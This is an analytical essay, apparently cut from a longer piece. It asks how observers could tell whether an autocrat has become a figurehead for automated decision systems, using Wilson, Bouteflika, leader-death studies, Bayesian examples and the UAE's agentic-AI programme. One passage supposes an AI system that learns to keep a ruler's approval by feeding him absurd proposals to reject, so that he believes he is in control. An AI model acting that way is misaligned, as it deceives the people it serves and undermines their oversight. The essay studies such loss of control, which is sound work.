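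It is unclear whether Mojtaba Khamenei governs, shares power with the Revolutionary Guards, or only lends them his name. A documented disagreement between him and the Guards that one side clearly won would do more to answer this than another video.

### Which signs appeared

| Sign | Wilson | Bouteflika | Mojtaba Khamenei, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions too fast to review | No, business slowed down | No, cabinet meetings became rare | Unknown |
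| Policy with no known author | Partly: unsigned bills, and notes in his wife's hand | Yes: letters that others read out | Possibly: written statements only |
| Unexplained reversals | Few, and critics complained of rigidity | At least one, in 2017 | Unknown |
| Shrinking staffs | No, but very few people could see him | No, but few Algerians could see him | Unknown, but few people report seeing him |

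The sign based on speed would have failed completely. Edith Wilson could read only so many papers in a day, so they piled up, and departments either waited or acted on their own. Human regents tend to produce backlogs, whereas software would tend to clear them, so an observer who learned from Wilson and Bouteflika to look for a government that had slowed down would miss one that software had sped up.

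The common feature was restricted access to the ruler, but this sign may not apply to a figurehead for an automated system either. The people around Wilson and Bouteflika hid them because both men were visibly ill. A ruler whose decisions come from an automated system could be healthy, give long speeches and meet anyone who asked.

### What happens to a country when its leader dies

A ruler's death removes him completely, which gives observers a cleaner test than illness. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used such deaths to measure how much national leaders affect economic growth. They studied 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. They left out assassinations because trouble in the country may provoke them, whereas the timing of a heart attack is more or less random.

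For each death they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, and left out the year of the death itself. If leaders made no difference, growth should change no more around these deaths than at other times. Jones and Olken express the comparison as a number, J, which should be about 1 if leaders don't matter. It came out at 1.31, which means that the variance of the changes was 31% larger than normal. This can be converted into the effect of a leader:

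θ = σ × √((J − 1) ÷ (T × (1 − ρ)))

Here σ is the ordinary year-to-year variation in growth, about 6 percentage points, and T is the five years. The last term, ρ, measures how alike successive leaders are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0, θ is about 1.5, so a leader one standard deviation above average (better than about five in six leaders) would add about 1.5 percentage points to growth every year.

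The effect came mainly from autocracies. For 29 autocrats J was 1.62, which implies an effect of about 2.1 points, while for 22 democratic leaders it was 1.00. In Mozambique, output shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who set up a one-party communist state. After he died in a plane crash in 1986, it grew by 2.4% a year. Leaders' deaths did not systematically raise or lower growth, because some of those who died had been good for growth and others bad. Inflation also changed after autocrats' deaths, but Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars.

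The contrast between the two kinds of regime is less firm than those figures suggest, because the evidence that democratic leaders don't matter is weaker than the evidence that autocrats do. With only 22 deaths, the tests could easily miss a modest effect in democracies, and one of them did find some effect under other definitions of democracy.

### Why a smooth succession proves little

If software made a country's decisions, replacing the ruler should change nothing, and J should be close to 1. But Jones and Olken also found no effect from a leader's death in democracies or in autocracies with political parties. A party, a legislature or a settled civil service can keep policy steady without software. The poorest countries showed no effect either, perhaps because their governments were too weak for any leader to change much.

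The test can also miss a leader's influence when the successor is similar. If ρ were 0.9, leaders who each moved growth by 1.5 points would raise the variance by only about 3%, too little to detect with 57 deaths. The test therefore can't distinguish a regime that always picks a like-minded heir from one where the choice of heir makes no difference.

The change in growth after a single ruler's death is also weak evidence of whether he mattered. Around autocrats' deaths, the spread of changes in growth was about 1.27 times the normal spread (the square root of 1.62). If the changes follow a bell curve, a succession with no change in growth is therefore only 1.27 times as likely when the ruler didn't matter as when he was a typical autocrat. Easterly and Pennings (2020) had the same difficulty in *Leader Value Added* when they estimated each leader's contribution separately, and found that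 few were statistically significant.

Observers can learn more from policies the dead ruler was known to care about, and from comparing the succession with earlier ones in the same country. If the last three successions each brought a purge and a new economic policy, and the next one, after the government adopted an automated system, brought neither, it becomes more likely that the system had been setting policy. But the party may just have learned to manage successions. Iran is a poor test of these signs because its leader was killed on the first day of a war that would have changed policy under any ruler.

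The fate of the people around the ruler may be more informative. Edith Wilson's influence ended on the day her husband left office. Police arrested Saïd Bouteflika about a month after his brother resigned. Relatives who govern through a ruler usually lose their power when he goes, which is why they hide his illness, but an automated system can stay in use under the next ruler. If the whole inner circle falls and policy continues unchanged, the circle probably wasn't making it, and an observer can concentrate on the institutions, the operators and the system.

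### Making better use of an absence or an audience

A ruler's temporary absence provides much the same test as an outage of the automated systems, except that the ruler is missing instead of the software. The observer should list beforehand the decisions the ruler has always made himself, such as pardons or the appointment of generals, and then check whether they stop. Wilson's 28 unsigned bills are a good example of such a gap. They went unsigned only because nobody would sign for him, and Edith insisted that she never signed official documents. If software had approved each bill when it arrived, the clearest public sign of his incapacity would have been missing. If pardons continue while the ruler is in a coma, that is strong evidence that he isn't choosing them, unless a deputy is openly acting for him.

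An audience with the ruler should be arranged differently from the one in 1919. The visitor should choose the subject after arriving and ask about several decisions from the past week on matters the ruler has always cared about, including which alternatives the ruler turned down.

The visitor should also ask for something and wait to see whether it happens. Suppose the ruler promises to free a prisoner whom the automated system has twice recommended keeping in jail. If the prisoner is released, the ruler can still overrule the system on at least one matter. If nothing happens after repeated promises, he may have lost control, or he may have been humouring the visitor. The system's operators could grant small favours to make the ruler look powerful, so a request they would want to refuse is a better test.

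### Rivals, memoirs and logs

Most of what historians know about Wilson's illness comes from people who had a reason to talk. Lansing resented the secrecy and wrote about it. Hoover and Edith Wilson published memoirs, and Grayson wrote notes to vindicate himself. Their accounts contradict one another on points such as the lights in the bedroom, which gives historians something to check. In Algeria the rivals were more dangerous, and the army chief publicly disowned a statement made in the president's name.

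A system that displaced a ruler might have no rivals of its own kind, no grievances and no memoirs to publish. Ambitious ministers would still surround the ruler, but they might blame each other for decisions the system had made. Human regents also overreach. The plan to give Bouteflika a fifth term brought millions of Algerians into the streets, and somebody in his circle must have wanted it badly. Software that needed no title or election might never provoke such protests.

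An automated system might leave logs, and a complete log could record what the system recommended, what it showed the ruler, when he opened the file and how many seconds later he approved it. Such a log would be far more exact than a memoir. It could quickly show whether he had ever rejected a general the system proposed, but not whether he understood what he approved.

Somebody would also have to keep the logs. Wilson's medical records survived because the family of his doctor, Grayson, kept them in four filing cabinets. A government's logs would normally sit on servers that the operators control, and if the operators had been governing in the ruler's name, they would have a strong reason to delete them. A backup copy held by a foreign supplier might be the closest equivalent to the Grayson family's files.

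## Combining the signs, with the United Arab Emirates as an example

Few observers will ever see a secretive government's logs. They are more likely to collect several weak signs, each with an innocent explanation, and then have to decide what the signs are worth together. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, provides a way to do this:

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so a 2% probability means odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.0204. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a sign if the ruler is a figurehead, divided by the probability of seeing it if the ruler is in control. The observer turns the new odds back into a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds.

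### Four weak signs and one strong one

Every number in this example is invented. An observer initially thinks there is a 2% chance that an autocrat is a figurehead, then finds all four proposed signs.

| Sign | Chance of seeing it if he is a figurehead | Chance if he is in control | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions too fast to review | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Policy with no known author | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
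| Shrinking staffs | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |
| Unexplained reversals | 75% | 50% | 1.5 |

If the signs were independent, the observer could multiply the four ratios to get 8.1. That would raise the odds from 0.0204 to about 0.165, which is a probability of about 14%.

But the signs probably aren't independent, because heavy automation can produce all four of them under a ruler who is firmly in charge. Software issues decisions quickly, gives different ministries' texts a common style, changes its answers after an update and lets a government employ fewer people. An observer who multiplies the ratios may therefore be counting heavy automation four times.

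Suppose that every government with a figurehead is heavily automated, as are a third of those whose rulers are in control. Suppose also that only heavily automated governments issue decisions faster than people can review them. The speed then proves that this government is heavily automated, which is three times as common under a figurehead. If the other three signs simply reflect automation, they add no further evidence. The joint ratio is then 3, and the estimate rises from 2% to only about 6%.

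Suppose the ruler also has several open conflicts with the system over things he has publicly demanded, and keeps losing. A ruler in control should win most such conflicts however much software he uses, so heavy automation doesn't explain the losses. If this happens to 30% of figureheads and to 2% of rulers who control heavily automated governments, the ratio is 15, and the estimate rises from 6% to about 48%. It stays below 50% partly because a ruler could lose on purpose, for example to blame the system for a pension cut that he wanted. Even if he really lost, he may have lost to the system's operators rather than to the system itself.

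The starting estimate matters as much as the ratios, and there are no known cases to base it on. The evidence in this example multiplies the odds by 45 (3 × 15). An observer who started at 0.2% would end at about 8%, and one who started at 10% would end at about 83%, even if they agreed about every sign.

Looking for a sign and not finding it is also evidence. If the observer had counted the decisions and found that officials had plenty of time to review them, the ratio would be 0.5 (40% ÷ 80%), and the estimate would fall from 2% to about 1%. If the government publishes too little for the observer to count the decisions, the observer has learned almost nothing and should leave the estimate unchanged.

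### What counting AI use leaves out

Outsiders can most easily measure how much AI a government uses. They can often find out how many services use AI agents, how many officials have had training and how much the government spends on it. A common criticism of these measures is that they don't distinguish people who gain power from people who lose it.

Two rulers could each hand half of their government's paperwork to AI agents. The first asks which dams have missed an inspection, gets a list within a minute and sends engineers the same day. Before he had agents, he would have waited a month for a list that left out the embarrassing dams. The second ruler gets a list of dams that the agents have decided to build, and signs it. Both governments have an adoption rate of 50%, but AI has made the first ruler more powerful and the second less powerful.

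Adoption figures are therefore mainly useful for identifying which governments could have this problem. In the invented example, proof of heavy automation had a ratio of 3, and learning that a government had gone from 500 agents to 5,000 might add little to that.

Counting the options a system gives a ruler is misleading in a different way. A control panel with a thousand unlabelled buttons gives him a thousand options, but he doesn't know what any of them will do. Where officials can speak safely, researchers could learn more by asking the system's users what they wanted, what they got and what happened the last time they disagreed with it.

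### When the government knows the signs

If a list of signs is published, the people whose power it is meant to expose can read it too. Operators could delay decisions, invent authors for policies, and stage refusals. If a ruler rejects 5 of 1,000 proposals a year, adding 50 absurd proposals for him to reject would raise his refusal rate from 0.5% to 5.2% without changing any real decision.

Signs that a ruler is in control are less reassuring if they can be staged. Suppose a ruler in control has a 50% chance of publicly overruling the system in a given year, while a figurehead has a 5% chance. Seeing the ruler overrule the system once would then lower the estimated probability that he is a figurehead from 6% to about 0.6%. If operators began to stage such events and the figurehead's chance rose to 40%, the same event would lower the estimate only to about 5%.

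The ruler doesn't have to take part in the deception. If he hasn't noticed that his wishes no longer matter, he may reject the absurd proposals sincerely and believe he is supervising closely. An AI system that had learned to keep his approval might supply such proposals without anyone telling it to.

A sign that a ruler is in control is hard to fake if a figurehead's government would find it much harder to produce than a real ruler's would. Either government can easily delay routine work or name an author, although the named author may struggle if someone questions him about the alternatives. A drill with the main system switched off reveals more, because a ministry whose staff can no longer make the decisions will have to stop work or secretly leave the system on.

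Decisions that hurt the operators are also hard to fake. If the ruler cancels the supplier's contract, the supplier has to lose the money for a staged cancellation to convince anyone. An observer should still check who gets the next contract, because the new company may have the same owners.

Observers can make staging harder by waiting until decisions come out and then choosing at random which ones to check. If they draw 20 decisions from 2,000 by lottery and investigate who argued for each, the operators would need a believable story for all 2,000. The government's old records also provide a baseline that it can't easily fake, because nobody can change the style of a decree printed in 2019 if foreign libraries have copies.

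A ruler who wants to attract investors and technology companies may instead greatly exaggerate how automated his government is. An observer who takes his announcements literally would then find signs of automation that hardly exists.

### What the Emirates have announced

The United Arab Emirates is a federation of seven emirates with hereditary rulers. Its president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, rules Abu Dhabi. Its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, rules Dubai and chairs the federal Cabinet. The public record does not show that either man has become a figurehead. The country is a useful example because its rulers have announced that they want AI to do a large share of the government's work.

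The UAE began with lawmaking. In April 2025 the Cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office, according to *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, a statement from the Dubai government's Media Office. The new office is building an AI system that connects federal and local laws with court rulings and public services. The system is supposed to track the effects of laws every day, find gaps and contradictions, and regularly suggest changes.

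The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle* reports that the prime minister then announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet, presumably without a vote, from January 2026. The system would also join the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, analyse their decisions in real time and offer technical advice.

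In April 2026, the prime minister announced the most ambitious plan, under which half of the federal government's sectors and services would move within two years to agentic AI, meaning systems of AI agents, "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The government will judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopt it. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president and the president's brother, oversees the project, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, runs the task force.

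Within days, the prime minister renamed a senior committee the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, with Sheikh Mansour as chairman. It reviews the policies and laws that federal bodies submit and makes recommendations to the Cabinet, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*. The Cabinet also approved a programme to train 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits, and chose the first services to convert. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* groups them into services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public.

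On September 2 the Cabinet launched an AI Advisor. Its 32 specialised AI advisers assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each subject before the Cabinet and make recommendations, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. The Cabinet also approved a system for issuing its decisions "within a governed framework", with support from agentic AI. The announcement doesn't describe the framework, so the system could be software that formats and circulates decisions after ministers have made them, or it could have much more influence over the decisions themselves.

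Finally, on November 25 the Cabinet approved a strategy for the whole project and a shared platform called FedAI, on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. According to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), the strategy's targets include cutting the time needed for government operations and developing strategies by at least 50%, and running at least 90% of the AI systems on secure government infrastructure. In March 2027, an AI assistant called Mira will start helping the public use government services.

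### How much of this is in use

Announcements are evidence of what a government intends, or wants people to think it intends. There is much less evidence of actual use, and most of it comes from the government or from outlets that repeat its statements.

Reports about the lawmaking system show how a prediction can become a claimed achievement as people repeat it. In 2025 the official statement predicted that the system would speed up legislation by up to 70%. By September 2026 the trade newsletter Middle East AI News, which discloses that it uses AI to help write its articles, was reporting that the system had "successfully accelerated" legislation by up to 70%. The newsletter gave neither a count of laws nor any drafting times. The figure may be right, but its exact match with the forecast is suspicious.

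The reporting on the AI member of the Cabinet has a similar gap. Middle East AI News reported that the plan followed a successful trial in Cabinet meetings, and its later article *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* described the system as deployed on all federal boards from January 2026. Neither article gives an example of advice that the system offered or of a board that took it, so boards could be using it at every meeting or not have used it since January.

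Some reports describe AI in use. In September, The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) reported that the council had used an agentic AI platform at a meeting for the first time, and that AI tools had shaped the discussion of important public programmes. The council governs the emirate of Abu Dhabi, so this is separate from the federal project. At the meeting, the crown prince approved a nursery project and the expansion of a strategy on living conditions. The report is good evidence that the council used the tools, but it doesn't establish whether the council would have decided differently without them.

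The federal government unveiled its first four agents in May. They handle procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, according to Faisal (2026), in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*. In June the government gave 50 federal bodies 90 days to build their own agents. But Middle East AI News reported in September that the project's first phase had mostly consisted of training people and surveying services, and that the launches would come in the next phase. So by early December 2026, the federal government had probably automated far less than half of its work.

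Some impressive figures have little to do with AI. The government completed more than 308 million digital transactions in 2025, or about 840,000 a day. Nobody could review that many decisions, but the figure is not by itself a sign of rule by software. A digital transaction can be as simple as paying a fee on a website, which people in many countries did long before AI agents existed.

### The four signs in the Emirates

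| Sign | What outsiders can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions too fast to review | A target to halve the time that government operations take | Decisions per reviewer, and how often people refuse |
| Policy with no known author | A shared platform, and a system that looks for contradictions between laws | Who proposed each policy and who chose its details |
| Unexplained reversals | No reversal that official announcements attribute to AI | When operators update the models or change their instructions |
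| Shrinking staffs | A plan to train 80,000 employees | How many people check the systems, control them or could replace them |

The government says it wants faster decisions, but halving the time an operation takes needn't reduce human review. If a permit takes ten days, nine of them spent in queues, software could cut the total to five and leave the official just as long to read it. The pressure on ministers is more worrying, because a minister whose career depends on adopting AI quickly may hesitate to reject what it produces, particularly if a high refusal rate would make the ministry look slow.

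The 32 advisers could also overwhelm the people they advise. If a Cabinet meeting covered 40 subjects and each adviser wrote one page on each, ministers would receive 1,280 pages. At two minutes a page, reading them would take about 43 hours, so ministers would need a summary. tbreak (2026), a technology site that cites The National and the state news agency, reports that the system will present a final recommendation on each subject. Whoever or whatever writes that recommendation will have considerable control over the agenda, though human cabinet secretaries have always had some of this power.

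It is easy to misread a cabinet's speed by counting its decisions. At the September meeting, the Cabinet approved the negotiation and signing of 70 international agreements and memoranda, compared with 15 at a meeting earlier in the year. The AI Advisor is unlikely to explain the increase, because the Cabinet launched it at that same meeting. It was also the first meeting of the new government season, so agreements had probably piled up over the summer.

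**Authorship.** The rulers announced the project, and Sheikh Mansour, Al Gergawi and other officials are publicly responsible for it. It is much harder to find out who proposes ordinary policies. The lawmaking system is partly meant to make federal texts more alike and less contradictory, so an observer who later measured that change would mostly learn that the system had worked.

News coverage can't settle authorship, since Emirati media often print the state news agency's text, as Gulf News did in its article on the November meeting. The wording was already uniform before anyone used AI. A better comparison would use the texts of federal laws and Cabinet decisions from before April 2025.

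**Reversals.** FedAI will have a single point of access called the National AI Gateway. If many ministries reached the same model through it, an observer could look for clusters of policy changes after each update to the model, but the government doesn't appear to publish the dates. If the ministries used different models, an update to one would affect fewer ministries and be harder to spot.

**Staff.** Training 80,000 people seems to be evidence against a shrinking staff, but the government also wants to reduce operating costs, and training figures don't show what people will do afterwards. An employee might learn to find mistakes in an agent's work or just to give it more work. The official plan's categories (leaders, technical staff, specialists, general staff and trainers) don't distinguish between these two kinds of training.

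Nine companies are helping with the training, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle and Amazon Web Services, as well as Emirati companies such as Presight and ai71 (Ata, 2026, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*). Suppliers know their own products best, but they have little incentive to teach customers when not to use them.

### Who can change the systems

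The list of FedAI's suppliers is less clear. On November 27 the government announced 17 partners, which Gokulan (2026) describes in *UAE's next AI leap* as national and international. Faisal names Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud among them but gives no source. On November 29, CairoScene's *UAE Government Announces 17 Partners for Federal Agentic AI Platform* (2026) reported that the full list was still unpublished and that one Emirati company, Arabic.AI, had confirmed it was taking part.

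Officials describe FedAI as sovereign, meaning that the government controls the infrastructure. That control would make it harder for a foreign company to switch the systems off, but it doesn't show who can edit a model's instructions, or whether Emirati engineers could detect a preference that a supplier had trained into it. The 90% target also means that if the government ran 200 AI systems, up to 20 could run elsewhere, and an outsider wouldn't know whether those 20 booked meeting rooms or advised the Cabinet.

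The government has created bodies that could supervise these systems. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority*, a new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority reports directly to the Cabinet. The article says the authority is likely to develop standards for auditing models and procedures for passing high-impact decisions to someone senior. Faisal also mentions an "Agent Control Tower" that AI systems and human reviewers will audit continuously. The number of human reviewers and what they are allowed to stop would be more informative than the number of agents.

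### Statements that humans lead

Emirati officials have repeatedly said that people will stay in charge. The prime minister's April announcement included the principle "People come first." Webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026) says more than 100 officials helped to launch the part of the project that deals with policy and long-term planning in August. Its motto is "human leads, AI enables", according to Middle East AI News. In September several members of a national experts' programme told the state news agency that the Cabinet's AI Advisor would support ministers without replacing people in decisions, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). One of them, Sultan Al Raeesi, added that AI's growing role in policy needed clear rules on transparency, verification and accountability.

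These statements may be consistent with the promise of autonomous decision-making, since rulers could choose the policies while agents decide individual permit applications. But they are weak evidence that this will happen, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a government whose ruler had lost control would say the same thing.

The rulers' own actions are better evidence. They started the project, chose who runs it, renamed one council, created a new authority and set a deadline for their ministers. This looks like rulers using AI to get more out of their government. The first services to move to AI are also far from the core of the rulers' power. Under the federal constitution, oil belongs to the individual emirates, so a federal AI agent that renews business licences does not control Abu Dhabi's main source of wealth.

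None of this guarantees that they will keep control. The people who introduce a system can come to depend on it, and the AI Advisor is closer to important decisions than a licensing agent is. These are reasons to watch the project, but they aren't evidence that anyone has lost power.

### What would change the estimate

The Emirates' openness makes the four signs less useful there. In the invented example, the signs raised the estimate because they revealed heavy automation. If the Emirates meet their target, observers will already know that the government is heavily automated, so fast decisions or similar drafts in 2028 should barely change the estimate.

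Data about disagreements would be far more useful. The best data would be a record of the AI Advisor's recommendations on major subjects, what ministers wanted beforehand, and what the Cabinet decided. If ministers had opposed 60 recommendations and won on 50 of them, that would be strong evidence that they were in control. If they had won on only 5, an observer would need to find out why, since the prime minister might have agreed with the system and overruled his ministers. It would be much more serious if he had opposed the recommendations himself and kept losing.

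A few other facts would help:

- whether a minister can put a subject on the Cabinet's agenda without going through the AI Advisor
- who can change the AI Advisor's instructions and its approved list of sources, and whether the rulers can replace those people
- how long ministers spend on its recommendations, and whether they spend longer on important ones
- whether ministries ever practise working without FedAI
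- what happens to a minister who rejects an agent's work and misses an adoption target as a result

The government could publish most of this without revealing what the Cabinet discussed. If it doesn't, that would be only weak evidence of a problem, because few governments publish anything similar about their human advisers.

Outsiders can prepare by collecting a baseline before the agents spread. They could save copies of federal laws, staff directories and job advertisements, and record how long ministries take to process applications, then do the same after Mira opens in March 2027 and again at the deadline in April 2028. They should also write down what the rulers say they want on subjects where the AI Advisor might recommend something else. If the Advisor's recommendations later conflict publicly with the rulers' wishes, observers can compare this dated record with what the government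 does.
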